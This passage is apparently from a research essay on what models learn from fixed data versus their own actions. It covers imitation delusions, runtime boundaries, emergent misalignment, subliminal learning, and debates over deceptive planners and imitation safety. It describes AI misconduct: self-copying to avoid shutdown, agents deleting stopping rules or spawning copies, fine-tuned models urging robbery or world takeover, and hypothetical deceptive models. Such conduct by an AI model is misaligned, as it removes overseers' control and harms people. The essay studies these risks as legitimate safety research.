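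Their prior also gives more weight to universes in which agents resemble each other. Describing two copies of a 1,000-bit program takes little more than 1,000 bits, while describing two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000, so a universe with the two copies starts with far more weight. As a result, what the agent learns about itself is also evidence about the others. Meulemans and colleagues see their agents as a theoretical model for current AI agents built on foundation models, which also predict actions and percepts jointly.

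This theory restores realizability only by assuming that the agent has unlimited computing power, which no network has. Its agents also learn about themselves from a history that includes their own actions, whereas a fixed dataset contains only the actions of people and earlier systems.

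## From recorded actions to the model's own actions

Engineers can turn a predictor into an agent by having it do whatever it predicts a recorded expert would do next. Each recorded action is an observation of someone else's choice, but once the model starts acting, the actions are its own and no longer carry the same information.

### What a recorded action reveals

Suppose the central bank also keeps a log of its emergency loans. Each record holds a struggling bank's accounts, an official's decision to lend or refuse, and whether the bank survived. Before deciding, the official read a confidential inspection report that was not recorded in the log. Among banks with a certain set of accounts, half were sound and half insolvent. The official lent to 90 percent of the sound ones and 10 percent of the insolvent ones. With a loan, 90 percent of the sound banks and 20 percent of the insolvent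 ones survived.

Let $c$ be the bank's hidden condition, $a$ the decision and $o$ the outcome. A model that fits the log learns

$$P(o \mid a) = \sum_c P(o \mid c, a)\,P(c \mid a)$$

In the log, 90 percent of the banks that received a loan were sound, so the probability of survival given a loan is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.83$. Now let the model decide, without the inspection report. Its choice has no connection with the bank's hidden condition, so the relevant quantity is

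$$P(o \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_c P(o \mid c, a)\,P(c)$$

which is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55$. The model lends to half of these banks, as the official did, and predicts that 83 percent of the borrowers will survive, but only 55 percent do.

More records would make the figure of 83 percent more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 55. Pessimistic offline methods wouldn't help either, because the log contains plenty of loans and plenty of refusals, so neither action looks unfamiliar. But if the log included the inspection reports, the two formulas would agree, because the decision would add no information about the bank beyond what the report contains.

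Asking the model for a good outcome can cause further errors. Suppose engineers set the outcome field to "survived" and let the model fill in the decision. Suppose also that 60 percent of sound banks and 5 percent of insolvent ones survive without a loan. In the log, 93 percent of the surviving banks were sound, so the model in effect treats the bank as sound and lends 89 percent of the time. The inference is unjustified, because the engineers entered "survived" themselves and the entry contains no information about the bank.

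### Treating one's own output as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls errors of this kind delusions. In its simplest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. The recorded expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model that has seen only the expert's choices and their results opens a box at random, then predicts with probability one that it will find the prize, when the correct probability is one half.

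Their correction is to treat the model's past actions as interventions and everything that comes from outside as ordinary evidence. The model then samples its next action from

$$P(a_{t+1} \mid \mathrm{do}(a_1, \ldots, a_t),\, o_1, \ldots, o_t)$$

Under this rule, what the model sees inside a box counts as evidence about where the prize is, but its own act of opening the box does not. Ortega and colleagues compare this to how the brain's motor system sends a copy of each movement command to the sensory system, which may be why people can't tickle themselves.

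They also simulated five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The recorded expert knew which machine was best but played it only 60 percent of the time, and each of the others 10 percent. The imitating model had 20 rounds to find the best machine, and they ran each way of updating three times. When the model treated its own plays as evidence, it settled on a bad machine in two of the three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three.

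Losing didn't deter the model because each losing play made it more confident in the bad machine. Suppose machine 1 is best and the model plays machine 3. An expert is six times as likely to play machine 3 if it is the best one (60 percent against 10), so the model multiplies the odds of machine 3 over machine 1 by 6. A loss on machine 3 is a third as likely if it is the best one (25 percent against 75), so a loss should then divide the odds by 3. Together, the two updates double the odds.

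The outcome depends on how informative the payouts are. If the best machine paid 95 percent of the time and the others 5 percent, each loss would divide the odds that the chosen machine is best by 19, and the model would soon abandon a bad machine. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) found sharp thresholds of this kind in a similar problem. When the feedback was informative enough, the imitator eventually matched the expert; otherwise it chose a machine at random and was still playing it after 2,000 rounds of feedback. The problem was milder when the expert made more mistakes, because the expert's choices then revealed less about which machine was best. An imitator that didn't count its own plays as evidence matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. Both imitators used exact probabilities, so poor training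 can't explain the difference.

Engineers had already seen similar behaviour in self-driving cars trained by imitation. Swamy and colleagues point out that these systems often repeat their last steering or braking action when they have a record of it.

A language model's actions are the words it writes. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which a model doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In the training text, people who named an author usually knew who it was, so the model treats its own guess as strong evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and builds on it in later sentences.

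This doesn't always happen. *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI* gives an example in which a model wrote that the Oder flows through Braunschweig, then wrote in the same sentence that it does not. (The river is the Oker.) This is only an anecdote, but it fits the analysis by Ortega and colleagues, who expect little difference between conditioning and intervening when other evidence about the hidden cause is strong. A large model's parameters contain a lot of such evidence about rivers, and much less about an obscure paper.

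Whether training on a fixed dataset exercises this difficulty depends on whether the model's input distinguishes its own words from recorded ones. If the two look exactly alike, the model will give the answer that training fitted to the recorded case, so the error results directly from successful training. If the input marks which words the model wrote, and no training example contains such marks, training doesn't exercise the difficulty. But marks alone don't solve the problem, because supervised fine-tuning often puts a person's answer where the model's own answer will later go, which teaches the model that text there reflects what the person knew.

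### Why recordings cannot supply the correction

Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching, a method for training a model to treat its own actions as interventions. The model predicts the expert's next action, samples an action from that prediction, and carries it out. The expert, who knows the hidden cause, then reveals which action he would have taken, and the loss depends on the probability the model gave that action. The model's own action becomes part of the history, but no gradient passes through it. The model is therefore trained on many histories in which its own choices were unrelated to the hidden cause, and it learns not to infer anything from those choices.

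A closed log can't provide those histories. If the model lends to a bank that the official refused, the log doesn't record what would have happened to that bank with a loan. Continuing the episode with the record of a bank that did receive one would bring the error back, because the official probably chose that bank for its soundness. Ortega and colleagues stress that more data wouldn't solve this problem, even if the log contained every possible sequence of actions and outcomes. Engineers would have to add assumptions about the hidden cause, and in 2021 the researchers considered how to do so an open question.

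Douglas and colleagues later showed that a model can lose the delusion without an expert if it trains on its own actions and their results. In their padlock game, a player flips 15 switches, one at a time, to match a secret code. Ten digits of the code never change, and the other five are random. The recorded experts knew the whole code, so the lock opened at the end of every recorded game. A small transformer trained on this log learned the ten constant digits and guessed the rest, but still predicted that the lock would open.

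The experimenters then trained the model further on its own attempts, with the failures recorded as failures. The divergence between its predicted distribution and the true one fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16 to 17 percent, so the extra training mainly corrected its predictions about its own success. The expert log was still valuable, because a model trained only on random play succeeded in about 0.05 percent of games.

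Douglas and colleagues also describe an error in how a model accounts for its own future actions. In a game of three rounds, a player chooses a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. Only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart. First-round hearts are therefore twice as common as diamonds among winners, so a model asked to play like a winner starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. Yet if it started with a diamond, it would choose two more and be certain to win. The model chooses the diamond too rarely because the recorded players usually didn't follow it with two more.

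Retraining the model on its own winning games gradually corrects this. The odds that it starts with a diamond are 1 to 2 at first and double with each round, reaching 4 to 1 after three rounds. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on an optimal policy if the original model gives every action some probability. They suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback may help language models for the same reason, but they tested only small models on simple games.

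### Small errors in long tasks

Imitation can also fail without any hidden cause, because one mistake may take the model into a situation that the expert never recorded. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bounds. Suppose the model departs from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step in situations the expert encounters, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Over $T$ steps, its expected total cost $J(\pi)$ satisfies

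$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy. There are $T$ chances to make a mistake, and each mistake may spoil up to $T$ steps.

For example, suppose a model predicts a sequence of identical bits by copying the previous bit, but flips it by mistake once in a thousand times. If the previous bit it copies is always correct, the model makes an average of 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps. If it copies its own previous output, a flip makes every bit wrong until the next flip, and the average rises to about 4.7. Over 200 steps, the model makes about 17.7 mistakes on average, nearly four times as many as over 100.

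Interactive correction can reduce this growth from quadratic to linear. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger, starts with the expert's recordings and then repeats a cycle. It runs the current model, collects the situations that the model reaches, asks the expert what he would do in each, adds the answers to the dataset and trains again. If the model now errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations that it reaches itself, then

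$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If a mistake only makes a car drift slightly out of its lane, $u$ is small because a good driver can steer it back. If a mistake can send the car over a cliff, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the linear bound becomes quadratic again.

The second bound depends on errors in situations that the model brings about, and nobody can list those situations before the model exists. The expert must therefore label data that the model has influenced, which is impossible with a fixed dataset. A broad dataset may contain some recoveries from similar mistakes, but not necessarily the ones this model needs.

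For some problems, the quadratic bound for recorded data turns out to be too gloomy. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reanalysed behaviour cloning, the plain supervised method of predicting the expert's actions. They assumed log loss, an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, a model that uses the same parameters at every step, and realizability, so that one of the available policies is the expert's own. Given $n$ recorded episodes and a finite set $\Pi$ of policies, the expected shortfall is then at most of the order of

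$$\frac{T \ln|\Pi|}{n}$$

which grows only linearly with $T$. The older argument bounds the error rate per step and then allows each error to ruin the rest of the episode. Foster and colleagues instead analyse whole episodes. A policy that departs from the expert anywhere in an episode can lose at most $T$, and longer recordings give training more opportunities to rule such a policy out. They also prove that, without further assumptions about the set of policies, interactive correction can't improve on this result.

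The quadratic growth returns if the model needs separate parameters for each step. It can also be unavoidable if the expert acts partly at random, although Foster and colleagues get linear growth under a condition similar to a small $u$. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the model's shortfall didn't grow with task length once the rewards were on a common scale. Results for language generation were similar but less clear.

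None of this helps the lending model. The official's choices depended on a report that the model never sees, so no policy available to the model matches the official's, and realizability fails. Swamy and colleagues prove that in such problems an imitator trained only on recordings may keep performing worse because of its early mistakes, even when an interactive learner would eventually match the expert. They tested this on simulated robots that had to run at a target speed known only to the expert. Giving the imitator its last five observations and actions made ordinary behaviour cloning perform worse, but not DAgger.

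### Choosing by evidence or by effects

Two theories of rational choice also differ over whether to evaluate actions using $P(o \mid a)$ or $P(o \mid \mathrm{do}(a))$. Evidential decision theory uses the first and recommends the action one would be most glad to learn one had taken. Causal decision theory uses the second and recommends the action with the best expected effects.

Suppose a bank's survival is worth 100 million euros to the public and a loan costs 30 million on average. In the log, 83 percent of banks with a loan survived and 10.5 percent of those without, so someone who treats the decision as evidence values lending at 53 million and refusing at 10.5 million. But a loan would raise the share of banks that survive only from 32.5 to 55 percent, so judged by their effects, lending is worth 25 million and refusing 32.5 million. A careful evidential reasoner could avoid this mistake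 by also taking into account that it hasn't read the inspection report. But the log contains no decisions by anyone in that position, so the reasoner would have to work out for itself what difference that makes.

Joint AIXI, the variant that predicts its own actions along with its percepts, has a similar flaw built in. Wyeth and Hutter show that when it considers an action $a$ after a history $h$, the weight of each hypothesis is proportional to

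$$w_i\,\nu_i(h, a)$$

where $w_i$ is the hypothesis's initial weight and $\nu_i(h,a)$ is the probability it gives to that history followed by that action. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely so far. Under one, the agent opens the left-hand door with probability 0.9 and finds treasure behind it. Under the other, it opens that door with probability 0.1 and finds nothing. Merely considering the left-hand door raises the treasure hypothesis to 90 percent. Wyeth and Hutter call this "a kind of sequential action evidential decision theory". In ordinary AIXI, only percepts change the weights, so considering a door leaves both hypotheses at 50 percent.

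A similar question arises for an oracle that has copies. Hudson and Treutlein call an oracle causal if it considers only the effects of its own prediction, and acausal if it also considers what that prediction reveals about the predictions of similar systems. For example, there might be twelve copies of the central bank's forecaster, each of which minimizes only its own next loss. Each copy can calm the markets by distorting its forecast slightly, which raises its own log loss by 0.010 but lowers the loss of each other copy by 0.005. A causal copy treats the other eleven forecasts as given, so it doesn't distort its own. An acausal copy expects all twelve to choose alike, so it distorts its forecast because the other eleven distortions would lower its loss by 0.055.

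Historical data can't distinguish causal oracles from acausal ones, because no prediction affects a recorded outcome. It can't distinguish consequence-blind oracles from consequence-aware ones for the same reason. Hudson and Treutlein hope that training will produce causal oracles by default, but they warn that a smart acausal oracle would behave just like a causal one on every historical example. The choice between the two is therefore unexercised. The lending model's error is different, because its training rewarded it for learning exactly $P(o \mid a)$.

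### What the runtime keeps of the boundary

The runtime, the software around a trained language model, turns the model's text into actions. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes a typical agent as a loop in which the model answers each prompt with reasoning and a request, such as a database search. The runtime carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, until a stopping rule ends the loop.

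Suppose the central bank builds such an agent to handle emergency loans. On Monday the model has no inspection report, guesses that a bank is sound, and the runtime saves the guess in a memory file. On Tuesday the runtime copies the file into the prompt, where the model's own guess looks like an inspector's observation. The runtime could label the note as a guess, but this helps only if the model has learned to treat labeled guesses differently from observations. A tool that retrieves the real inspection report would help much more, because it would reveal the hidden cause.

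How much of the Cartesian boundary survives depends on the part in question:

| Part of the boundary | During training on a fixed dataset | In an agent with tools and memory |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Settled before training starts | Depend partly on the model's earlier outputs |
| Outputs | Affect only the loss and the update | Can change the world, within the runtime's permissions |
| Parameters | Change only through the update rule, barring hardware faults | Stay frozen unless a tool can reach them |
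| Memory | No record of earlier outputs | Files that the model, users or other programs may be able to edit |
| Rules for permissions, retries and stopping | No role in choosing the model's outputs | Sit in the runtime, on a machine that tools may be able to reach |

The runtime still connects the model to its environment through a narrow channel of text, so engineers can log every request, block some tools and limit how often the model uses the others. The model is still like a player with a screen and a controller, but the game now includes the player's notebook, which is the memory file, and perhaps the console. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* counts an agent's memories among its internal states, which the environment should affect only through observations. If a colleague edits the memory file overnight, the environment has changed the agent's internal state directly. We can restore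 the boundary by drawing it around the model alone and counting the file as an observation, but the agent that handles the loans is the model and the runtime together.

Permissions protect the boundary only while the model's tools can't change them. An agent that can only search a database and propose loans can't edit its stopping rule, but one that can run any command on the machine that hosts its runtime might delete the rule, stop the process or start another copy, much as AIXI's robot might drop the anvil. Its training on recorded text gave it no experience of what such commands would do to it.

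*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* argues that agents trained on passive records can describe a plan fluently but estimate poorly whether they can carry it out with a particular tool. Reinforcement learning on tool use can improve those estimates, but it also tends to move control from the runtime to the model, which learns when to stop, what to remember and how to recover from errors. Engineers can change a stopping rule in the runtime by editing a line of code, but changing a learned stopping habit requires further training or an external rule that overrides it.

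## What models learn about themselves and their goals from fixed data

Suppose the prompt of the central bank's loan agent begins by describing the model as an AI assistant. The model did not have that role during pretraining, but its training text included news reports, novels and research papers about AI systems, many of which describe how companies train, test and deploy them. Although the model's outputs could not change this text, the text can affect what the model does once a prompt identifies it as an AI system.

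### How text about AI reaches a model's behaviour

A pretrained model predicts how a document continues. Suppose a prompt describes an AI assistant whose operators are about to shut it down, and the assistant can either accept this or copy itself to another machine. If the AI copies itself in 30 percent of similar passages in the training text, a well-trained model gives that choice a probability of about 30 percent. This is a prediction about a character when the model is continuing a novel, but it becomes the system's own decision when the model runs as an agent, because the runtime carries out what the model outputs.

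Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested how much such text matters by training four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on roughly 550 billion tokens of text. One model got ordinary web text. For another, they used a list of terms to flag documents about AI or hostile non-human minds, then replaced the flagged documents, which made up about 9 percent of the data. The other two got the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 percent of the data. In one model's synthetic documents, AIs in high-stakes situations chose the misaligned action, and in the other's they chose the aligned action.

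The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. The synthetic documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The experimenters held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect carried over to new situations.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations like those in the documents | Misaligned choices, held-back situations |
|---|---|---|
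| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Without text about AI | 31% | 22% |
| With added misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| With added aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned option half the time, so 45 and 51 percent show little preference for misbehaving. The gap between the first two rows is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes a model's choices worse. Documents about aligned AIs had a much larger effect than removing text about AI, and their effect carried over to new situations. Documents about misaligned AIs had a small effect that did not carry over.

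All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning on stored pairs, so their data stayed fixed. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned option 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained with aligned documents. Unexpectedly, the model trained with misaligned documents also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. They had the resources for only one run of each model, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting as an agent.

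Pretraining still poses part of this difficulty, because a model can't reach a low loss on documents about AI without learning what the AIs in them tend to do. But pretraining doesn't require the model to infer its own conduct from theirs, since no pretraining document contains a decision that this model made as an assistant.

### Aims that need no influence over the data

Subsystem alignment, the problem of parts of a system pursuing their own aims, also doesn't depend on the learner influencing its data. It can arise whenever the parameter space contains such systems and the dataset doesn't distinguish them from the intended one. Suppose a company trains a model on replies from its help desk, and in every record the most useful reply was also the most polite. A model that aims at usefulness and a model that aims at politeness have the same loss. Training only on these records makes the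 problem harder to fix, because the learner can't look for a customer for whom the most useful reply isn't the most polite.

The best-known experiments on how training on a narrow task can change a model's broader behavior concern emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) recounts that the model then gave answers about killing people and taking over the world to questions unrelated to code. A control model fine-tuned on secure code did not. The model trained on flawed code gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked for their interesting results, but only 6 percent of the time on 48 questions that they had registered in advance.

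Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). Models fine-tuned on correct advice in the same fields stayed aligned. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money fast by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so the effect doesn't come from models losing their learned refusals.

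Wang and colleagues then looked for what had changed inside the models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into separate features, and fitted it on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. One feature, which they named the toxic persona, became more active in all the misaligned models. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers. A plausible explanation is that bad answers are evidence about who is answering. Pretraining text contains many malicious characters, and making such a character more likely lowers the loss on thousands of bad answers at once.

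Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced persona features in four open models back to web text. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made between 17 and 35 percent of answers misaligned, compared with less than half a percent after good advice. Among a million web documents, those that most activated the harmful features were stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same content did. Either the answer format or the machine-written phrasing must therefore matter as well as the content.

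The effect is less general than early reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned twelve open models on insecure code, twice each, with secure-code controls. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times, and three others did once. All twelve became misaligned when trained on reckless medical advice, which helps explain why Vetter and colleagues saw the effect in much smaller models. Advice that endangers patients is more similar to the test questions about harm than insecure code is. In the insecure-code runs that produced misalignment, the models had learned 93 percent of the task on average before the broader misalignment appeared, so developers could often avoid it by stopping training early.

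Training loss on a fixed dataset of flawed code doesn't test for emergent misalignment, because two models that write the same code have the same loss even if they would answer a question about ruling the world differently. Which of these models training produces seems to depend heavily on the model before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict alignment scores on individual questions from the model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning. They also tried different learning schedules but found no strong case of a run with better broad alignment at the same or a lower training loss. This makes it less likely that training can always easily reach a harmless solution, although results from one narrow task and a handful of schedules can't rule that out.

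These experiments show that training on fixed examples of one behaviour can change many others. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents about aligned AIs to pretraining didn't prevent this effect. The experiments don't show a mesa-optimizer. A persona feature changes the character of a model's answers, but nobody has shown that it searches for ways to reach a goal.

### Models that describe their own dispositions

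Fine-tuning can also change what a model reports about itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises another 2025 experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky choices. When they later asked a model how it tends to choose between two lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking", though they had never trained it to describe itself. If the central bank fine-tuned a model on the decisions of officials who refuse most loans, the model might likewise call itself cautious, even if no record contained the word.

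Plunkett and colleagues ran a more exact test. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between options using randomly generated weights for different attributes. The models could report these weights fairly accurately without being shown any of their own choices. The weights were random, so the models couldn't have learned them from pretraining text.

Behavioral self-awareness may require only a small change to a model. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a rank-1 adapter, about the smallest trainable add-on, is enough to produce it. A single steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activity, reproduces the whole effect. The representations were specific to each domain, so the experiment gives no evidence of a general store of self-knowledge.

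Accurate self-description also seems to be rare outside such experiments. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that deployed models describe themselves roughly as any language model would. Across seven tests, the correlation between self-reports and measured behaviour averaged about 0.08. The paper's explanation is that "nothing in training selects for accurate self-models", which is close to the definition of an unexercised difficulty. A risk-seeking model that called itself careful would have fitted Betley and colleagues' training data equally well. Developers can add examples that teach self-description, but these can go out of date, as labels about a model's own accuracy do.

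### Preferences that travel through numbers

A trait can also enter a model through data that doesn't mention it. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, researchers give a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls. The teacher then generates sequences of numbers, and the researchers filter out any reference to the trait. A student model fine-tuned on the numbers acquires the trait too.

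A model with two parameters shows how this can happen. Let its output about numbers be $u + v$ and its preference for owls be $v$, with both parameters starting at zero. Training the teacher to prefer owls sets $v = 1$, which also changes its output about numbers to 1. The student starts from the same zeros and is trained only to match the teacher's output about numbers. Gradient descent on the squared error raises $u$ and $v$ equally until each reaches 0.5, so the student ends up with half the teacher's preference for owls. If the student's preference were $u - v$ instead, the same training would match the numbers just as well but leave the preference at zero.

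The same reasoning works for larger models if the changes are small. Suppose fine-tuning moved the teacher from the shared starting parameters by $\Delta$, and let $J$ hold the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. With squared error and step size $\eta$, the student's first gradient step is $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, and

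$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^\top J \Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

To this approximation, the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the training inputs are about.

This account relies on a shared starting point, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) holds that transfer requires one. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found otherwise in many more runs, mostly with Pythia, a family of small open models. They compared each student's probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal with that of control students, which had trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

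| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different in both | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Chance alone would rarely put more than about 4 percent of the runs above every control. Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared starting point, but it is much weaker without one.

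Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that preserved only how often each number appeared. This kept 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in Pythia but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo, another family of open models. Much of the signal in Pythia was therefore in the frequency of each number, which is easy to compute, though nobody reading the numbers would connect it with an animal.

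The students were small, and longer training strengthened the transfer but damaged their language ability. It is also unclear what a student acquires. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that most studies use a teacher with a preference for something, so they can't show whether the student has acquired the preference or whether the concept has only become more prominent in it. *Beyond Owls* (2026) makes the second explanation less likely for some traits. Its students, trained only on numbers, became better at counting letters and attempted hacks in 58 percent of episodes of a game, though they performed worse than their teachers.

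Subliminal learning is another difficulty that the training doesn't test. In the toy model, $u = 1$ and $v = 0$ would fit the numbers perfectly without any fondness for owls, and the loss doesn't favour this solution over one that includes the fondness. The risk comes from the pipeline, because developers often train new models on the outputs of old ones and check those outputs by their meaning.

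### Whether prediction produces a planner

All these traits appeared without any incentive for the model to influence its data. Passive prediction could also produce a model that plans over real-world consequences, which would be more worrying. Steven Byrnes and Evan Hubinger disagreed about this possibility in the discussion of Byrnes's 2021 essay on predictive learning.

In Byrnes's argument, training encourages a behaviour if a model that does a little of it scores better than one that does none, and a model that does more scores better still. Planning meets this test for a robot that earns rewards in a factory, but not for a model trained only on postdiction. Even a crude plan may help the robot get materials. The postdiction model might well contain a mesa-optimizer that searches for good ways to process the text, but Byrnes expects a poor search criterion to lead only to poor guesses.

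Hubinger replied that a model can be dangerous even if training never selected it for its effects. He expected deception mainly because a deceptive model might be simpler than the alternatives, so training could find it without any pressure in its favour. Such a model would have some goal in the world and predict well during training because doing so served that goal.

Byrnes found this plausible for the factory robot but not for a predictor. The robot has to plan in order to negotiate with suppliers and repair itself. Once it can plan, the simplest capable design may be one that plans towards a very simple goal, such as turning every pixel of its camera white, and does its job as a means to that goal. A predictor doesn't have to plan in the world, so one that can't would predict equally well and be simpler. Byrnes then objected to his own answer, saying that the ability to plan might come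 automatically with other abilities that prediction needs, such as building models of the world and searching over strategies. Hubinger said this objection was essentially his view.

Their disagreement therefore depends on how much longer a good predictor's description becomes when planning is added. Suppose training favoured simple models as strongly as AIXI's prior does, which is only a rough comparison. If planning takes 30 extra bits to describe, the model without it is favoured by about a billion to one before training. If the model already needs planning to predict people who plan, both versions include those 30 bits, and the odds depend only on the bits that give the planner a goal of its own and connect it to the output.

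Byrnes's premise looks weak for language models. Models trained on passive text can describe plans fluently, so they have learned at least part of what planning requires. But none of the experiments above shows a pretrained model using a plan to choose its own outputs, which is different from knowing how people plan. Emergent misalignment supports Hubinger's more general point that fixed data can produce a harmful disposition that nobody rewarded. It is poor evidence for deception, however, because the affected models revealed their misalignment as soon as someone asked, whereas a deceptive planner would have given harmless answers and waited.

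### The safety case for imitation

Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* defends a conclusion close to Byrnes's for systems trained to do what a human would do. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, and an advanced imitator should imitate well. The paper then answers six counterarguments, most of which describe a part of the imitator taking over the whole.

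One of the six starts from the fact that good prediction requires decisions about where to direct attention. A part of the predictor that makes those decisions might learn that it could predict better with all the world's computers. Cohen and Hutter answer by comparing two models this part could have of its own actions. Model N covers only the actions' effects inside the computation, up to when the prediction is output. Model M also covers their effects on the outside world. Both fit everything that has happened so far, but Model N is much simpler.

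Cohen and Hutter argue that the part needs more than a good predictor's detailed model of Earth, even though that model includes the computer the predictor runs on, because the model contains only the action the part actually takes. To choose between actions, the part also has to represent what would follow from the ones it doesn't take, and connecting those outcomes to a model of Earth requires extra complexity. This strengthens Byrnes's side of the earlier dispute, because the connection would add complexity even if the ability to plan added none.

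Cohen and Hutter reply to the argument from deception by considering how gradient updates would change a deceptive imitator. Such a model must contain a part that computes what a human would do, because it has to output that during training. The scheming part then only has to approve the result, which a constant "yes" would do equally well. Updates should therefore gradually remove the scheming part or put its parameters to better use. Cohen and Hutter admit that this argument is not conclusive. It is harder to make if the two parts share parameters, as they easily might in a large network.

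In another of the six arguments, a model comes to believe it is the superintelligence in a story and acts out the ending. Cohen and Hutter think this is unlikely unless someone arranges it. They add that a human author couldn't write a working plan for taking over the world, so an imitation of the author couldn't either. Their second point is stronger than their first, because developers routinely tell models that they are AIs, and Tice and colleagues found that stories about AIs changed what such models chose.

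Research on emergent misalignment partly supports the case for imitation. Vetter and colleagues note that all the datasets known to cause it came from language models, and their own human-written documents didn't reliably do so. Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment from human-written data only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. But these findings also limit how far the argument applies, since today's language models learn from text by AIs as well as by people, and fine-tuning fits a few thousand recent examples without checking that the model still matches the rest of its training text. The argument's conclusion also concerns only extinction, so it doesn't rule out other harms, such as theft by a model that faithfully imitates an embezzler.

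### Predicting an AI instead of a person

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which Hubinger wrote with four colleagues, is more hopeful about pretraining than his replies to Byrnes might suggest. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a model to really pursue the aim it was trained for, and its authors consider prediction the easiest case they know of because the goal of predicting well is so simple. They think deceptive agents are relatively unlikely to emerge from language-model pretraining and hope that tools for inspecting models can deal with the remaining risk.

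The paper compares a language model's training data to the output of a camera, where the camera is the whole process that turns events in the world into internet text and then into part of a dataset. A prompt works like a partial photograph, from which the model infers what kind of world would have produced it. The main danger is that the model may infer a world in which an AI wrote the text. Suppose a user prompts the model for the rest of a brilliant proof dated 2040. The model assigns equal prior probabilities to human and AI authors, but it estimates that one in ten AI authors would write this well and only one in a thousand human authors would. It should then assign a 99 percent probability to an AI author. If the model also predicts that powerful AIs will be malicious, an accurate continuation may be what a malicious AI would write.

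A predictor could cause harm in this way without being deceptive or having any goal beyond accuracy. The proposed remedy is to choose prompts that make the model predict people doing difficult work in a world without advanced AI. The results of Tice and colleagues suggest another remedy, which is to change what the model expects of AIs.

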